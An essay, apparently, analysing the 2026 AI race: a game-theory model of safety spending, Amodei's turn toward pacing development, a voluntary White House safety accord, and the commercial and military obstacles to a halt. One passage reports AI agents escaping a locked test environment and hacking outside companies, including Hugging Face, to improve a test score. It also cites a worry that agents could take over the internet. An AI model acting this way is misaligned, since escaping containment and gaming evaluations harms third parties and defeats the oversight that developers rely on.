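In the model, if the risk from developing at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and neglect of danger to others are enough to explain the race, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume full-speed development.

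The model leaves out governments, foreign rivals and the money customers pay during the race. With four companies instead of three, for example, each would spend 95% of its computing on research and 5% on safety, leaving none to serve customers, and no real company could pay its bills that way. Income from customers might slow the race by making companies keep more computing for sales, or speed it up by rewarding whoever has the best AI. Gan also ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the three companies, so even the common rule might let companies move faster than is good for the public.

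### From "untenable" to a call for a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build the same systems nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would continue, because AI has great economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. Domestically, he thought even simple measures met political resistance because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He preferred to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead and let them use some of that time to develop AI more carefully.

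In May, Anthropic made a fuller security case for staying ahead. Its *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to help governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between nations.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and that outside observers linked the two. The timing alone doesn't show a motive. Warning that its product is dangerously powerful may help a company sell shares, but a pause would threaten the growth that investors are paying for.

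That same month, Amodei proposed rules like those for aircraft, with independent tests and government power to block unsafe models. He left open stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear materials that could be used in weapons. According to Koonin, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order because he did not want to obstruct American leadership in AI, then issued a weaker one that lets developers voluntarily share models with government evaluators.

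By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a detailed case for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. A week later, the employees published their statement asking for tools to slow AI down. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing to build superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

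On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace and put safety ahead of growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also convinced him that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

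1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei believed that researchers could now make good use of extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI, but a year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

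Amodei was still not proposing a halt, and his essay explicitly lets companies continue training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Since January he had come to accept slowing down, but his objection to stopping had barely changed.

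### How investors, Trump and China responded

Investors had a lot to lose from a slowdown. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, reported that AI optimism had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. Those share prices depended on growth that a slower pace would at least postpone.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to

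- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and signs that they are not following human intentions
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Its text says governments might later turn the steps into law, but it sets no limit on the speed of development. It is therefore much closer to Amodei's first step than to his second.

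In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but the companies would race faster as that work made development safer. If every company raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The model does not measure how well the audits would catch a dangerous system.

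A voluntary accord fits Trump's earlier policy. According to Koonin, an executive order in December 2025 sought to override state AI laws, and the June 2026 order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Some senior economic advisers wanted more, arguing that companies should show that frontier models are safe before releasing them.

China's position is harder to establish. The Fudan analysis is academic and predates the September call, so it is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments in an emergency without requiring either to slow AI development.

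### Which objections are commercial and which are military?

Some motives for rejecting a halt would remain even if AI were useless to armed forces and spies. Investors would still dislike a slowdown, Koonin's farmers and oncologists would want better tools, and companies would fear losing customers to rivals.

If frontier AI had only civilian value, the objections about China would be much weaker. China could still continue for economic reasons, but the United States would risk losing sales rather than a war. Trump's concern for American leadership in AI doesn't distinguish commercial from military leadership. Amodei also combines the two when he promises that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. His three steps separate them better, because limits among companies in democracies address commercial rivalry and talks with authoritarian governments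 address military rivalry.

Suppose two of Gan's three companies are American and follow the common rule, while the third is foreign and keeps spending 50% on research. By Gan's formulas, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%, roughly half the reduction from a rule covering all three. But the foreign company has a 96% chance of winning the prize. An American government might accept some lost sales for the added safety but still refuse the rule if it expected the winner to gain a military advantage as well.

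In Gan's model, a military advantage would work like a larger prize. If the prize rises from half to three-quarters of the industry's final value, each company uses 95% of its computing for research and the risk reaches 81%. If the prize falls to a quarter, each company uses about 8% and the risk is 49%.

The military argument may be exaggerated. Bauschard (2026, *The Race to What?*) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances, so it is unclear how a slightly better model would produce domination. If a small lead is worth less than governments assume, commercial rivalry accounts for more of the resistance to a halt.

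Civilian value can also influence a government that talks mainly about China. Amodei observed in January that data centres already accounted for a substantial part of American economic growth, which tied the government's political interests to the finances of large technology companies. Officials in that position have an economic reason to oppose a halt, even if they mention only the military one.

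### When would companies support a common rule?

American chemical companies supported a treaty that let them keep their products, and DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it had substitutes to sell. AI companies would have neither advantage under a halt, so they would support one only if they believed it protected them from something worse.

In Gan's scenario, a halt does benefit every company. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the unrestricted common rule more than triples each company's expected value, and a rule that adds only a year roughly doubles it. If the risk is 25%, the unrestricted rule adds only about a fifth, by the same formulas. Executives who think the risk is even lower may see little reason to accept years of delay.

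The rule also has to bind everyone who could win the race, including companies that have not yet entered it. Koonin warns that a company could escape national rules by moving abroad, spreading its work across several places or publishing its models.

Companies would disagree about the terms of a halt because, unlike in Gan's model, some are ahead of others. A leader might welcome a rule that stopped everyone where they were, while a follower would prefer one that let it catch up first. But if followers could train models as good as the leader's during a halt, the leader would lose the main reason customers pay it more.

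Some safety measures can spread without a rule requiring them. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for hiring an auditor or publishing test results. It is less likely to work for slowing development, because in Gan's scenario a company that slows down while its rivals race cuts its expected value from $48 billion to $34 billion.

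If companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would end. In Gan's ideal case, this would slow them to the same pace as a common rule would. But each company would have to give away its most valuable secrets, and foreign rivals could read them too.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to delay better products may look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Gan notes that the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may already raise antitrust concerns, although the accord covers only safety controls. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. So even if all the companies wanted to slow down, they might have to wait for a government willing to authorise it.
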